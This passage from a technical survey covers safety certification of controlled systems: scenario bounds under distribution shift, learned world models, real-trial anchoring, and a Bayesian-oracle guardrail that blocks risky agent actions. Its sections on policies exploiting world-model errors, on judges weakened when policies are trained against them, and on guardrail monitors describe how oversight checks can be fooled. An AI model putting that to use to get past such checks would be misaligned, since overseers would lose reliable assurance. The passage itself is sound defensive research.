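With hundreds of parameters, nobody can check all the neighbours of a sampled day one by one. An interval MDP covers them all if its intervals contain every transition probability that can arise from parameters within δ of the sample. If the interval MDP's worst-case crash probability is at most 1%, every neighbouring model passes. As with merged models, the worst case may combine winds that never occur together, so some good models may fail. This loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Schnitzer and colleagues prove more generally that scenario bounds still hold when a stricter requirement replaces the true one for each sample.

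Checking only the extremes of a neighbourhood can miss violations inside it. In the one-parameter chain described earlier, the requirement holds at *v* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.9 but fails at most values in between. An engineer who sampled *v* = 0.7 and checked only the ends of a neighbourhood of radius 0.2 would wrongly conclude that the requirement holds throughout.

Emre Erdoğan and Garud Iyengar developed this idea in *Ambiguous chance constrained problems and robust optimization* (2006). Their ambiguity set contains every distribution within a given Prohorov distance of a central one. They draw samples from the central distribution and require the solution to satisfy the constraint for all parameter values near each sample. The proof uses the Strassen-Dudley theorem, which states that if the Prohorov distance is at most δ, there is a pairing in which the partners are more than δ apart with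 probability at most δ. The argument above then gives

Q(unsafe) ≤ P(within δ of unsafe) + δ.

A Prohorov set uses a single number to limit both a distance and a probability, so its size depends on whether the engineer measures wind in metres per second or in knots. Heinlein and colleagues also object that the Prohorov distance is hard to compute even for common distributions. A two-parameter version, usually called a Lévy-Prokhorov set, uses separate limits. A share ρ of days may change in any way, and the others may move by at most δ. The remainder is then ρ. Setting δ to zero gives the total variation bound again.

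### Optimising against the worst distribution

Another line of research centers the ambiguity set on the data rather than on P. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) starts from the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N samples a probability of 1/N. It minimizes the objective over decisions whose risk is at most ε under every distribution within Wasserstein distance W of the empirical distribution.

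The worst distribution in this set is found by moving the samples closest to the unsafe set, each just far enough to become unsafe, until the total allowed movement W is used up. Moving one sample by a distance *x* uses *x*/N of W. If all 1,000 days in the rock-face example lie exactly 0.1 percentage points from the unsafe set, a W of 0.005 percentage points is enough to move 50 of them. The worst-case risk is then 5%, which equals W/δ, so this remainder can be exact.

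Shen and Jiang (2021), in *Convex Chance-Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, restate the requirement as a condition on distances. The fraction ε of the samples nearest the unsafe set must lie, on average, at least W/ε from it. For ε = 5% in the example, the 50 nearest days must be at least 0.1 percentage points away on average. A few days may be closer if others are far enough away to keep the average up, which a test with a fixed δ doesn't allow.

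Finding the best decision under this condition is harder than checking it. For linear safety conditions, Chen and colleagues turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Shen and Jiang note that the problem is strongly NP-hard when the set is centred on the samples. They show that if the set is centred on a smooth distribution, such as a normal one, the problem becomes convex for some kinds of constraint. These results don't directly cover a drone policy, whose crash probability is not linear in the weather parameters.

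### Scenario programs with enlarged samples

When the engineer also uses the samples to choose the policy, the bound has to account for that choice as well as for the shift. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, extend scenario theory in this way. They surround each sample with a region of possible changes and define the adversarial risk as the probability that some point in a new sample's region violates the requirement. The adversarial complexity counts the samples whose regions reach or cross the boundary of what the design can handle. It replaces the ordinary complexity in the two-sided bounds of Garatti and Campi. If the regions have radius R and the deployment distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance μ of P, the risk after the shift is at most

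ε(adversarial complexity) + μ/R.

With 1,000 samples, β = 10⁻⁵ and an adversarial complexity of 10, the first term is 3.6%. If μ is a twentieth of R, the total is 8.6%.

The design and the certificate can use different regions. An engineer might optimise against only a few altered versions of each sample, or none, and still get a valid bound for the full region. A design that ignores the alterations will usually have a higher adversarial complexity and so a weaker bound. The theory covers convex problems in which the design may violate some samples for a penalty. Campi and colleagues suggest applying it to devices that engineers design with simulated data and then use in the real world.

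In *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025), Pantazis, Mignoni and colleagues apply the bound to a car park that sells storage in the batteries of parked electric cars. The operator schedules energy trades without knowing when drivers will leave. They set μ = 0.001 and try 30 values of R between 0.003 and 0.25. The remainder μ/R falls from 33% at the smallest radius to 0.4% at the largest, but larger regions raise the adversarial complexity. Because they pick the best R after seeing the results, they divide β = 10⁻⁵ by 30.

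Pantazis and colleagues then test the schedules on 40 shifted distributions within the permitted distance, with 10,000 draws from each. The robust schedules, which allow for the shift, stay below their certified risk with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 training samples. With 2,000, the schedule that ignores the shift has a violation rate above the robust schedule's certified risk. But the paper reports the average violation rate over the 40 distributions, while the theorem bounds the rate for the worst permitted distribution, so the test is less strict than the guarantee.

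The method can also work without a model of the system. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) use recorded trajectories to estimate the regions a system will pass through at each moment. Each whole trajectory counts as one sample, so its successive positions may depend on each other. For the drone, this would give a corridor that contains most future flights even if they differ somewhat from the recorded ones.

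### Where the radius comes from

All of these bounds take ρ, r or W as given, and they are only as reliable as that number. An engineer with plenty of independent draws from Q doesn't need an ambiguity set, because testing the policy on those draws bounds the risk under Q directly. An ambiguity set is useful when such data are scarce or don't exist yet, but the radius is also hardest to estimate then.

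Data alone can't give a useful limit on the total variation distance between P and Q. Suppose P is continuous, and Q is either P itself or a distribution that gives equal probability to each of a trillion models previously drawn from P. In the second case the distance is 1, because P gives those trillion models a combined probability of zero. Yet 1,000 draws from Q look the same in both cases unless a model repeats, which has a probability of about one in two million in the second case. A limit calculated from the draws therefore can't be reliably valid in both cases unless it is 1.

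Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, point out that a Kullback-Leibler set around the empirical distribution never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous, however large the set's radius. This is because every distribution in the set gives a positive probability to each recorded value, while a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero.

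Structural assumptions can solve this problem. If there are only ten types of weather, the frequencies observed over 1,000 independent days differ from the true ones by an average of at most 4.7% in total variation. Assuming a smooth density or a family such as the normal distributions also helps, but the bound then depends on that assumption.

A Wasserstein set around the data can contain a continuous distribution, but the radius it needs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Suppose that each of *m* parameters is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the distance between two models is the largest difference in any parameter. The models within *x* of a given sample fill at most (2*x*)ᵐ of the space, so N samples cover at most N(2*x*)ᵐ. To cover half of it, *x* must be at least

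½ · (1/(2N))^(1/m).

With 1,000 samples and one parameter, this is 0.00025. With 15 parameters, as in one of the drone models above, it is 0.30. At least half of all new days are more than 0.30 away from every sampled day, so the Wasserstein distance between the data and the true distribution is at least 0.15. A million samples would only reduce the 0.30 to 0.19. The required radius shrinks roughly like N^(−1/m) when *m* is above 2, so halving it with 15 parameters takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

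This is a good reason to sample from P and check the neighbourhood of each sample, rather than build a set around the data that is large enough to contain P. The binomial bound accounts for the sampling error for any number of parameters, and the radius only has to cover the difference between P and Q.

Engineers can sometimes set that radius from physical knowledge. If the wind gauges are accurate to within 0.2 m/s, each day's true wind speeds are within 0.2 m/s of the recorded ones, however many gauges there are. For other shifts, Pantazis and colleagues suggest calibrating the radius from historical variation. An engineer could compare past years with each other, but this assumes that the coming year won't differ from them more than they differed from each other. Long and colleagues observe that formulas for a certified radius depend on constants that are rarely computable, such as the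 lowest value of an unknown density. In practice, people tune the radius until the results look good, and so lose the guarantee.

### Conformal bounds under shift

Conformal prediction reduces each model to one score, such as the crash probability s(θ), so the ambiguity set can apply to the distribution of scores. This avoids the difficulty with many parameters, but the engineer has to know how far the crash probabilities might shift.

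Long and colleagues compare two ways of allowing for a shift: going further up the ranking of scores, or adding a margin to the threshold. Under a Lévy-Prokhorov shift of the scores, both corrections are useful. If a share ρ of the scores may change in any way and the rest by at most γ, then for any threshold τ

Q(s > τ + γ) ≤ P(s > τ) + ρ.

Suppose the highest crash probability among 1,000 models is 0.8%, γ is 0.1 percentage points and ρ is 2%. The crash probability is then at most 0.9% on all but 3.15% of days. If the operator permits a risk of at most 2%, no finite threshold can guarantee that limit.

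Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, measure distribution shift by total variation alone. They train a neural network to judge when optimisation software has found a good enough solution and can stop. Conformal calibration ensures that at least 95% of the solutions are within 0.1% of the best possible. If new problems come from a distribution within ρ of the calibration distribution, the guarantee falls to 95% − ρ. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, robust versions of conformal prediction are not too conservative when the shift is small. The margin gives little protection when the shift is much larger than expected.

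A certificate that makes no allowance for shift can fail when the distribution changes. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough, and use the Clopper-Pearson bound to certify that at least 90% of the answers are right. In one task, the classifier has to recognise what a user is asking for, and some requests fall outside the categories it knows. Such requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation data. When they made up 30%, only 75.3% of the answers were right. That increase means a total variation distance of at least 0.2375, almost five times the ρ in the drone example.

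Because only the mix of requests had changed, Priye and colleagues could correct for it by reweighting the calibration examples. With the exact weights, 93.5% of the answers were right, but the classifier answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting doesn't help if the requests stay the same but the right answers change, just as new weather weights don't help if the drone's rotors wear out. In that case, they recalibrated on newly labelled examples. When the change affected 5% of cases, recalibrating restored the accuracy but roughly halved the share of requests answered, and at 10% the classifier stopped answering. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time after 2,000 checks.

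If only the mix of weather types can change, the drone engineer can certify each type separately and needs neither the weights nor the radius. The risk under any mix is a weighted average of the risks for each type, so it can't exceed the largest of them. With 1,000 passes in calm weather, 1,000 in storms and half of β for each, the bound is 1.21% for every possible mix, even if storms rise from 2% of days to half. The number of models needed for each type grows slowly with the number of types, but quickly as the true risk approaches the limit. For an error limit of 10% and an 80% chance of obtaining each certificate, Priye and colleagues calculate that one group with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 examples. With fifty groups, each needs 450, or 13,407 if the true error rate is 9%.

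## Drawing the sampled models from a learned world model

Thirty years of weather records contain about 11,000 days, so an engineer who needs more models has to generate them. The generator might be a physics simulator or a neural network trained on past flights to predict how the surroundings respond to the drone. P is then the distribution of the generator's output. If the policy passes in 1,000 independent draws, its risk is at most 1.15% with β = 10⁻⁵, but this risk is the share of generated days on which the policy would fail. More passes would lower the bound even if the generated valley didn't resemble the real one.

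### Five kinds of generator

| Generator | One draw | P | Are the draws independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised physics simulator | One setting of wind, mass, friction and so on | The ranges and weights the engineer chose | Yes, if the engineer draws each setting separately |
| Posterior distribution | One set of parameter values | The engineer's beliefs after seeing the data | Often only approximately |
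| Ensemble of neural dynamics models | One trained network | The networks that training can produce from one data set | Yes, given the data set |
| Video or interactive world model | One starting scene, with the model's responses to the policy | The distribution of starting scenes | Yes, if the scenes are separate draws |
| Simulator written by a language model | One program | The programs the language model writes for a given prompt | Yes, if each program comes from a fresh conversation |

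Domain randomisation is the use of a randomised physics simulator. According to *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026), it is the standard way to prepare a policy for the real world, but it gives no safety guarantee there.

Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, draw models from a posterior distribution. They start with a family of models and a prior over its parameters, then use recorded inputs and outputs to infer the parameters and the system's hidden state. To get nearly independent draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo, they suggest keeping only widely spaced draws or running a separate chain for each. Each chain also has to run until its starting point has little effect on the draws, and there is no rigorous rule for how long that takes.

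Each of their draws also includes the random disturbances the system will meet, so it corresponds to one flight rather than one environment model. The resulting bound limits the chance that a flight goes wrong. To bound the risk as defined here, the engineer would draw only the parameters and the current state, and check the 1% crash limit over many disturbances for each draw. An earlier article, *Learning-Based Optimal Control with Performance Guarantees for Unknown Systems with Latent States* (2023), applied the scenario approach to the same kind of draws. Lefringhausen and colleagues found that method conservative and slow, and now test each controller on separate draws.

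An ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Ensembles are usually small. If a policy passes in all five members of an ensemble, the risk bound is 45% at 95% confidence, and it applies only to another network trained on the same data.

Video world models generate what a robot's cameras would show after each of its movements. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the company's Veo video generator for this purpose and used an image editor to add new objects and backgrounds to the starting scenes. A thousand videos generated from one starting scene still include only one sampled scene, so N is 1 in the bound on new scenes.

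*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that a language model write simulators in PRISM's input language, which Storm can check exactly. The language model would revise its program after each check, so successive versions would not be independent. Programs from fresh conversations would be independent, but they could all contain the same error about wind.

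### Three errors that more samples cannot reduce

Suppose the policy is unsafe only in storms, which occur on 2% of real days. The generator can mislead the engineer in three ways.

The generator produces storms too rarely, on only 0.01% of days. A sample of 1,000 days contains no storm about 90% of the time. A sample of a million days contains about 100 storms, but the estimated risk settles at 0.01%, while the real risk is 2%.

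**Missing situations.** The drone's rotors sometimes ice up, but no flight in the training data encountered ice, so the generator never produces it, no matter how many models are drawn.

**Wrong dynamics.** The generator produces storms as often as they really occur but underestimates the gusts beside the rock face. It gives the drone a 0.1% chance of hitting the rock at each of the five steps, when the real chance is 1%. The model checker computes a crash probability of 0.5%, so the model passes, but the real crash probability is 4.9%.

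In all three cases, a larger sample only brings the bound closer to the risk in the generated valley. If the engineer knows the true frequencies, the reweighting described in the previous section can correct the first error, but it can't restore a missing situation. Correcting the dynamics takes real data from the situation where they are wrong, and even that may not help if the generator has the wrong form. For example, if a family of models has no term for ice, more flight data will narrow the posterior around the wrong parameter values.

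*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compares physics simulators with learned ones. A physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. The survey also warns that realistic pictures can hide physical errors.

### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

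Suppose that no recorded flight went behind the ridge. Every network in the ensemble has to predict the wind there from flights elsewhere, and networks with the same design and data tend to make similar predictions. Part of each network's error comes from the data and design, which all the networks share, and part comes from its random starting weights. Drawing more networks reveals only the error from the starting weights. If all 1,000 networks predict calm air behind the ridge, the policy passes all 1,000 tests, but every test depends on the same unchecked prediction.

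Disagreement between the networks is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Tangri and Calliess describe a training method, SPiDR, that penalises a policy for entering states where randomised models disagree. That penalty cannot steer the drone away from a place where all the models are wrong in the same way. Training each network on data from a different drone or season would help, unless the drones avoided the ridge in all of that data too.

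Wang and colleagues point out a related problem when the world model shares data or internal representations with the policy it evaluates. If neither has learned to recognise a power line, the policy flies into it while the world model predicts a clear path.

### Measuring the generator's error

A generator with a known error can still support a guarantee. Suppose a flight has T steps, and let η be the average total variation distance between the generator's prediction for the next state and the true distribution, over the states that the policy visits on a real flight. We can turn the generated flight into a real one by replacing the generator's steps with real steps one at a time. Each replacement changes the crash probability by at most the error at that step, so

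|real crash probability − generated crash probability| ≤ Tη.

If a flight has 200 steps and the generated crash probability is 0.9%, the per-step error η has to be at most 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, to guarantee the 1% limit.

Delgrange reviews methods that measure this kind of error, called abstraction error, while they learn a world model small enough for a model checker. The methods compare the learned model's transition probabilities and rewards with those of the real environment. According to Delgrange, current estimates are conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed or that the agent has explored every state. These assumptions are a serious limitation because η depends on the states the new policy visits, while the data come from older policies. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot trained in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts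 that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it.

A world model can rank actions incorrectly despite a small prediction error, or correctly despite a large one. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions when their values are nearly equal, in which case choosing the worse action loses little value. It also shows that a model can have the largest possible total variation distance from the true environment and still give every policy its exact value. For example, a generator that places the drone a millimetre too far north in every prediction would have a distance of 1, but might get every crash probability right.

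### Policies that exploit the generator's errors

Optimising a policy in a learned model makes the model's errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 possible routes all have a real crash probability of 2%, and the generator's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.4% on average. An engineer who picks that route picks the one whose risk the generator underestimates most, and the route passes the 1% limit in the generated valley.

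The earlier remedy for overfitting was to test the finished policy on fresh models, which works when the policy has adapted to the particular models in the sample. Here the error is in the learned world model that generates the sample, so fresh models drawn from it contain the same error and the policy passes again. The engineer needs real data or a generator that does not share the error.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that such errors are almost unavoidable. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in the real environment. If policies may change their behaviour over time, a world model can avoid this only if it ranks all policies exactly as the real environment does, or if all policies have equal value in at least one of the two. The theorem does not establish how much worse the model's higher-valued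 policy is in the real environment. Under a relaxed definition that allows some error, exploitability is avoidable if the agent plans over a short enough horizon.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) tests this on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a walking figure. The physics simulator stands in for reality, and an ensemble of five networks is the learned model. The ensemble ranks 45 policies for each body almost as the simulator does, with rank correlations of 0.96 for the cheetah and 0.80 for the walker. Ariq and Ahmad then train ten policies for each body a little further inside the ensemble. These policies' scores in the simulator fall by an average of 22 points for the cheetah, where the original 45 policies scored between 40 and 116, and by 29 points for the walker, where the original 45 scored between 24 and 171. The scores predicted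 by the ensemble do not rise on average, unlike in the textbook pattern, where the predicted score rises while the real one falls.

When the number of finished policies to choose from rose from 8 to 32, the loss from choosing the one the ensemble rated highest nearly doubled for the walker but shrank for the cheetah, where the ensemble was already almost perfect.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods for judging robot policies. It finds that, for every kind of judge, a high score becomes weaker evidence about the task as verdicts take fewer resources and become more frequent. It also notes that training a policy against a judge breaks the assumption behind conformal prediction, because the policy's behaviour no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration data.

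### A generator that finds situations for training

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) combines scenario theory with a generative model, which is used to find situations for further training. The bounds come from trajectories in the original environment, and each sample is a whole trajectory rather than an environment model.

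Prashant and Easwaran first train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. They then train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data and can generate similar data, on camera images of the states that the policy reaches. In the compressed space, they fit two linear functions called barrier certificates, each of which marks a region of states as safe, with one stricter than the other. States that only the looser certificate marks as safe are "tentatively unsafe". They use the autoencoder to generate more states like these, and continue training the policy from starting positions that led to such states.

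With 1,000 trajectories and a confidence of 99.9%, they report a lower and an upper bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour:

| Task | After ordinary training | After further training with their method | After further ordinary training instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (a simulated four-legged robot) | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 0.21 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.43 |

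The method assumes that every starting state is safe, that the strict region lies inside the generous one, and that training trajectories are representative of those in deployment. The last assumption amounts to assuming that P equals Q, though Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. The autoencoder learns only from states the policy has visited, so it provides no support for that assumption.

Both bounds rely on the earlier theorem about discarded samples, which gives only an upper limit on the risk and so doesn't support the lower figures. Prashant and Easwaran also replace the theorem's sum with a simpler formula that can be too optimistic. For a certificate with two adjustable numbers and no violations in 1,000 trajectories, their formula gives a bound of 0.47%, while the theorem gives 0.92%. The 0.47% bound could be false in about 5% of samples instead of the promised 0.1%. For a finished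 policy, it would be simpler to count the unsafe trajectories in a fresh sample and apply the binomial bound.

### Predicted and real success rates

Several groups have run the same robot policies in a learned world model and in reality. In the largest comparison, Choromanski and colleagues ran more than 1,600 real trials with eight policies and five tasks for a two-armed robot. Their model ranked the policies accurately. It also predicted which changes to the scene would lower success rates the most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real rates. But the predicted rates were lower than the real ones, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the model's videos.

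In *PlayWorld* (2026), each policy has 20 real trials and 50 simulated ones, and the correlation between real and simulated results is 0.88. A safety bound depends on the failure rate itself, and a high correlation does not show that the predicted rates are right. If a world model predicts failure rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three policies that really fail 10%, 20% and 40% of the time, the correlation is exactly 1. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) evaluates whether a world model preserves the ranking, success rates and risk profile of real policies, but one of its key measures is also a correlation. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) concludes that predicted success rates are useful for ranking policies but do not always match the real ones.

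The predictions err in both directions. Veo's predictions were too pessimistic, but in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) both world models made the tasks easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predictions with a physics simulator and finds that earlier world models often show a robot completing a task after it has failed to grasp the object. Their predicted success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average. *DreamTrue* reduces this error to 7.1 points, which is still far too large for checking a 1% limit.

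*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause of the false successes. Robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of failure to learn from. Tu and colleagues alter the recorded movements, let the model predict what follows, and reward predictions that match the altered movements and look physically plausible. This teaches the model about failures without videos of real ones, but the result depends on how accurately the reward identifies plausible failures.

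Settings chosen to save computing time can also lead a world model to rank policies incorrectly. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that generated video in only two refinement steps ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

A judge must also decide whether each generated video shows a failure. If the judge misses a share *m* of unsafe models, the risk bound becomes ε/(1 − *m*), by the same argument as for false bounds from simulated flights. Missing 30% would raise a bound of 1.15% to 1.64%. But *m* is hard to measure. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* checks its judge on 48 real episodes, 24 of them failures. Even a judge that recognised all 24 could have a miss rate as high as 11.7% at 95% confidence, and it might do worse on generated video.

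These studies also have too few real trials to test predictions about rare failures. A policy that fails 1% of the time would probably not fail at all in 20 trials.

World models are more convincing as a way to find failures. Choromanski and colleagues added hazards to the generated scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one video, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. When the researchers recreated such scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same way. This kind of search for counterexamples is called falsification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) classes it among the methods that give weaker guarantees than verification. A search that finds no failures proves little, although a confirmed failure is informative even if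 the world model is poor.

### Anchoring the bound with real trials

Suppose the engineer flies the drone once on each of 50 independent real days and it never crashes. With 95% confidence, the chance of a crash on a new day is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

If the engineer could check the 1% limit on each of the 50 days and the policy passed every time, the same formula would bound the risk. This bound would not depend on a simulator, so none of the three generator errors could affect it.

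Adding a million successful simulated flights cannot lower the 5.8% bound unless the engineer assumes something about the simulator. Suppose the simulator never produces a crash, whatever happens in reality, and the real crash probability is 5.7%. The engineer then has more than a 5% chance of seeing 50 safe real flights and a million safe simulated ones, so a method that reports a bound below 5.7% after such results would be wrong more than 5% of the time. Without an assumption about the simulator, the engineer needs 299 crash-free real flights to reach a 1% bound at 95% confidence, regardless of the number of simulated flights.

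Simulation can help more when failures are common. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that corrects many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. The engineer simulates a large number of environments, runs real trials in a random few of them, and computes

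estimated failure rate = average in simulation + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials.

For example, suppose the drone is late on 15% of simulated days. On 60 paired days, it is late 10 times in reality and 7 times in simulation. The correction is 3/60, or 5 percentage points, so the estimate is 20%. The real trials alone would give 16.7%, but those 60 days seem to have been easier than average, since the simulated drone was late on only 11.7% of them.

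The confidence interval is valid for any simulator, however inaccurate, if four conditions hold. The environments must be independent draws from the deployment distribution, the ones tested for real must be chosen at random, the scores must have known bounds, and the engineer must not tune the simulator on the paired results. One version of the method, which *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses, computes separate intervals for the correction and the simulated average and then adds them. It assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the correction because real trials are scarce.

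How much the simulator helps depends on how well it predicts individual trials. If real and simulated scores vary equally, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the correction to vary less than the real scores. Badithela and colleagues tested robot arms that pick up and place objects, using 60 paired trials and a physics simulator. Their method saved more than 25% of the real trials at a correlation of 0.72, more than 20% at 0.59, and none at about −0.05. Extra simulations soon stopped helping because they do not reduce the uncertainty in the correction. The test also met the conditions only approximately, because most of the simulated objects came from a public library rather than from the collection used in the real trials.

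A simulator that ranks policies well may still help little with this kind of correction. Ariq and Ahmad compared pairs of policies from the same starting conditions, hoping that the ensemble's errors would be similar for both policies and cancel out. The correlations between the errors were only 0.007 for the cheetah and 0.09 for the walker, because different policies soon led the body along different paths. Ariq and Ahmad therefore use the ensemble to decide which policies to test first, and reject a policy only on real results. With at most eight real tests per policy, their method could certify its choice in only 13% of cases for the cheetah and none for the walker.

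Tangri and Calliess train a new policy in a simulator and assess it without test flights, using real trajectories of a safe policy already in use. Suppose the old policy passes a pillar on the left half the time, and the new one would do so 80% of the time. Each recorded flight that went left gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each one that went right gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The weighted crash rate estimates how often the new policy would crash. A poor simulator cannot invalidate the guarantee, but it may produce worse policies or increase the number of recorded flights needed.

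The old policy must at least occasionally take every action that the new one might take. The weights also multiply over a flight. If the new policy is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each of the 200 actions in a flight, that flight's weight is about 17,000, and a few such flights dominate the estimate. The method therefore requires a known upper limit on the weights, which in practice keeps the new policy close to the old one. The engineer must also choose the new policy without looking at the recorded flights used to test it. To allow an unlimited series of new policies, Tangri and Calliess divide the permitted error probability among the tests, much like the rule for repeated attempts described earlier.

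## Using such bounds to argue that an AI system is safe

A scenario bound can be one step in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the guaranteed safe AI framework, the bound would be the verifier's output. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define a specification as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier takes the same pair, may also use random inputs, and returns a set of numbers meant to contain the specification's true value for that pair. The system qualifies if the result falls in a range that people have declared permissible.

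For the drone, the world model is the whole family of weather models together with P. (Formally, the day's weather parameters become a hidden part of the state, drawn once before take-off.) The specification's value is the share of weather models in which the crash probability stays within 1%, and the random input is the draw of 1,000 models. If a policy fixed beforehand passes in all of them, the verifier returns the interval from 98.85% to 100%, with β = 10⁻⁵. The engineer may then assert exactly this:

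> With 99.999% confidence over the draw of the 1,000 models, the crash probability under this policy exceeds 1% in at most 1.15% of the weather models that P generates.

This sentence is about the weather models that P generates, not the real valley. To make the same claim about the days on which the drone will fly, the engineer needs two premises: that those days follow the distribution P, and that each model reproduces the wind of the day it stands for. If both hold and the bound is true, the overall chance of a crash on a new day is at most about 2.1%.

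*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification (whether developers built the system correctly) from validation (whether it was the right system to build). The theorem is part of verification. Validation includes checking whether a 1% crash limit is what people in the valley need. The two premises about the weather need separate evidence.

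The confidence figure is wrong if a developer draws new models after every failure and reports only the last set. An outside auditor can prevent this by drawing the models after the developer submits the policy.

### A dangerous model with a probability of 0.5%

A scenario bound allows the policy to fail in up to a fraction ε of models, however bad the consequences. Other verifiers treat unlikely models differently, so a policy that passes under one verifier can fail under another. Suppose the engineers have three theories about the turbulence behind the ridge and have calculated each one's posterior probability from the available data.

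| Turbulence | Posterior probability | Probability of a crash on each flight |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 0.2% |
| Strong | 19.5% | 0.8% |
| Extreme | 0.5% | 100%, into a chemical plant |

An engineer who tolerates failure in 1% of models accepts the policy, because only the extreme theory violates the crash limit and its probability is 0.5%. With so few theories the engineer doesn't need to sample, but sampling would lead to the same decision. In 10,000 draws from the posterior, the extreme theory would come up about 50 times, and 50 failures give a risk bound of about 0.87%, which is below the 1% tolerance. The bound is correct, but the first flight still has a 0.5% chance of destroying the plant.

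An engineer who requires safety even in the worst model will reject a policy that is unsafe in any listed model, however improbable that model is. Whether a given policy passes then depends entirely on which models the engineers listed.

Weighting the theories by posterior belief gives an average crash probability of 0.82%, so the policy passes. It no longer passes if the engineers average the harm instead. If a disaster at the plant does as much harm as 100,000 ordinary crashes, the expected harm of a single flight equals that of 500 ordinary crashes. Averaging can therefore account for how bad the rare outcome is, if someone is willing to estimate its harm numerically.

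*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method between the average and the worst case. A guardrail checks each action before the agent takes it, using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable, and a theory counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

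The extreme theory comes last, so the combined probability is 100% and the theory counts as plausible only if α is at most 0.5%. With α = 0.8%, the highest crash probability among the plausible theories is 0.8%, and the drone may fly. With α = 0.4%, the highest crash probability is 100%, and the drone stays on the ground.

Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee that helps with choosing α. Suppose α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, which is its probability before any data arrive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never underestimates the true probability of harm, at any time or for any action. The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. This reciprocal does not increase on average as data arrive, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. If it never grows that much, the posterior probability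 stays above δ times the prior, and therefore above α, which keeps the true theory on the plausible list.

Suppose the extreme theory had a prior probability of 0.5% and the engineers want δ = 5%. To be protected if that theory is true, they need an α below 0.025%. The drone then stays on the ground until new data make the extreme theory far less likely, and those data have to come from wind gauges because the drone isn't flying.

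The guarantee doesn't require independent observations. When observations are independent, Bengio and colleagues also prove a result for a simpler rule, which uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. The products here are 0.16%, 0.156% and 0.5%, so the rule selects the extreme theory and blocks the flight. This rule is safe only after enough data, and the theorem does not give the amount.

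One experiment tested the guardrails on a simulated agent that chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, where a reward that is too large causes an explosion. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as the plain posterior average. The experiment also shows that risks from single actions add up over a run. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, a run of 25 actions ends in an explosion with probability 93%.

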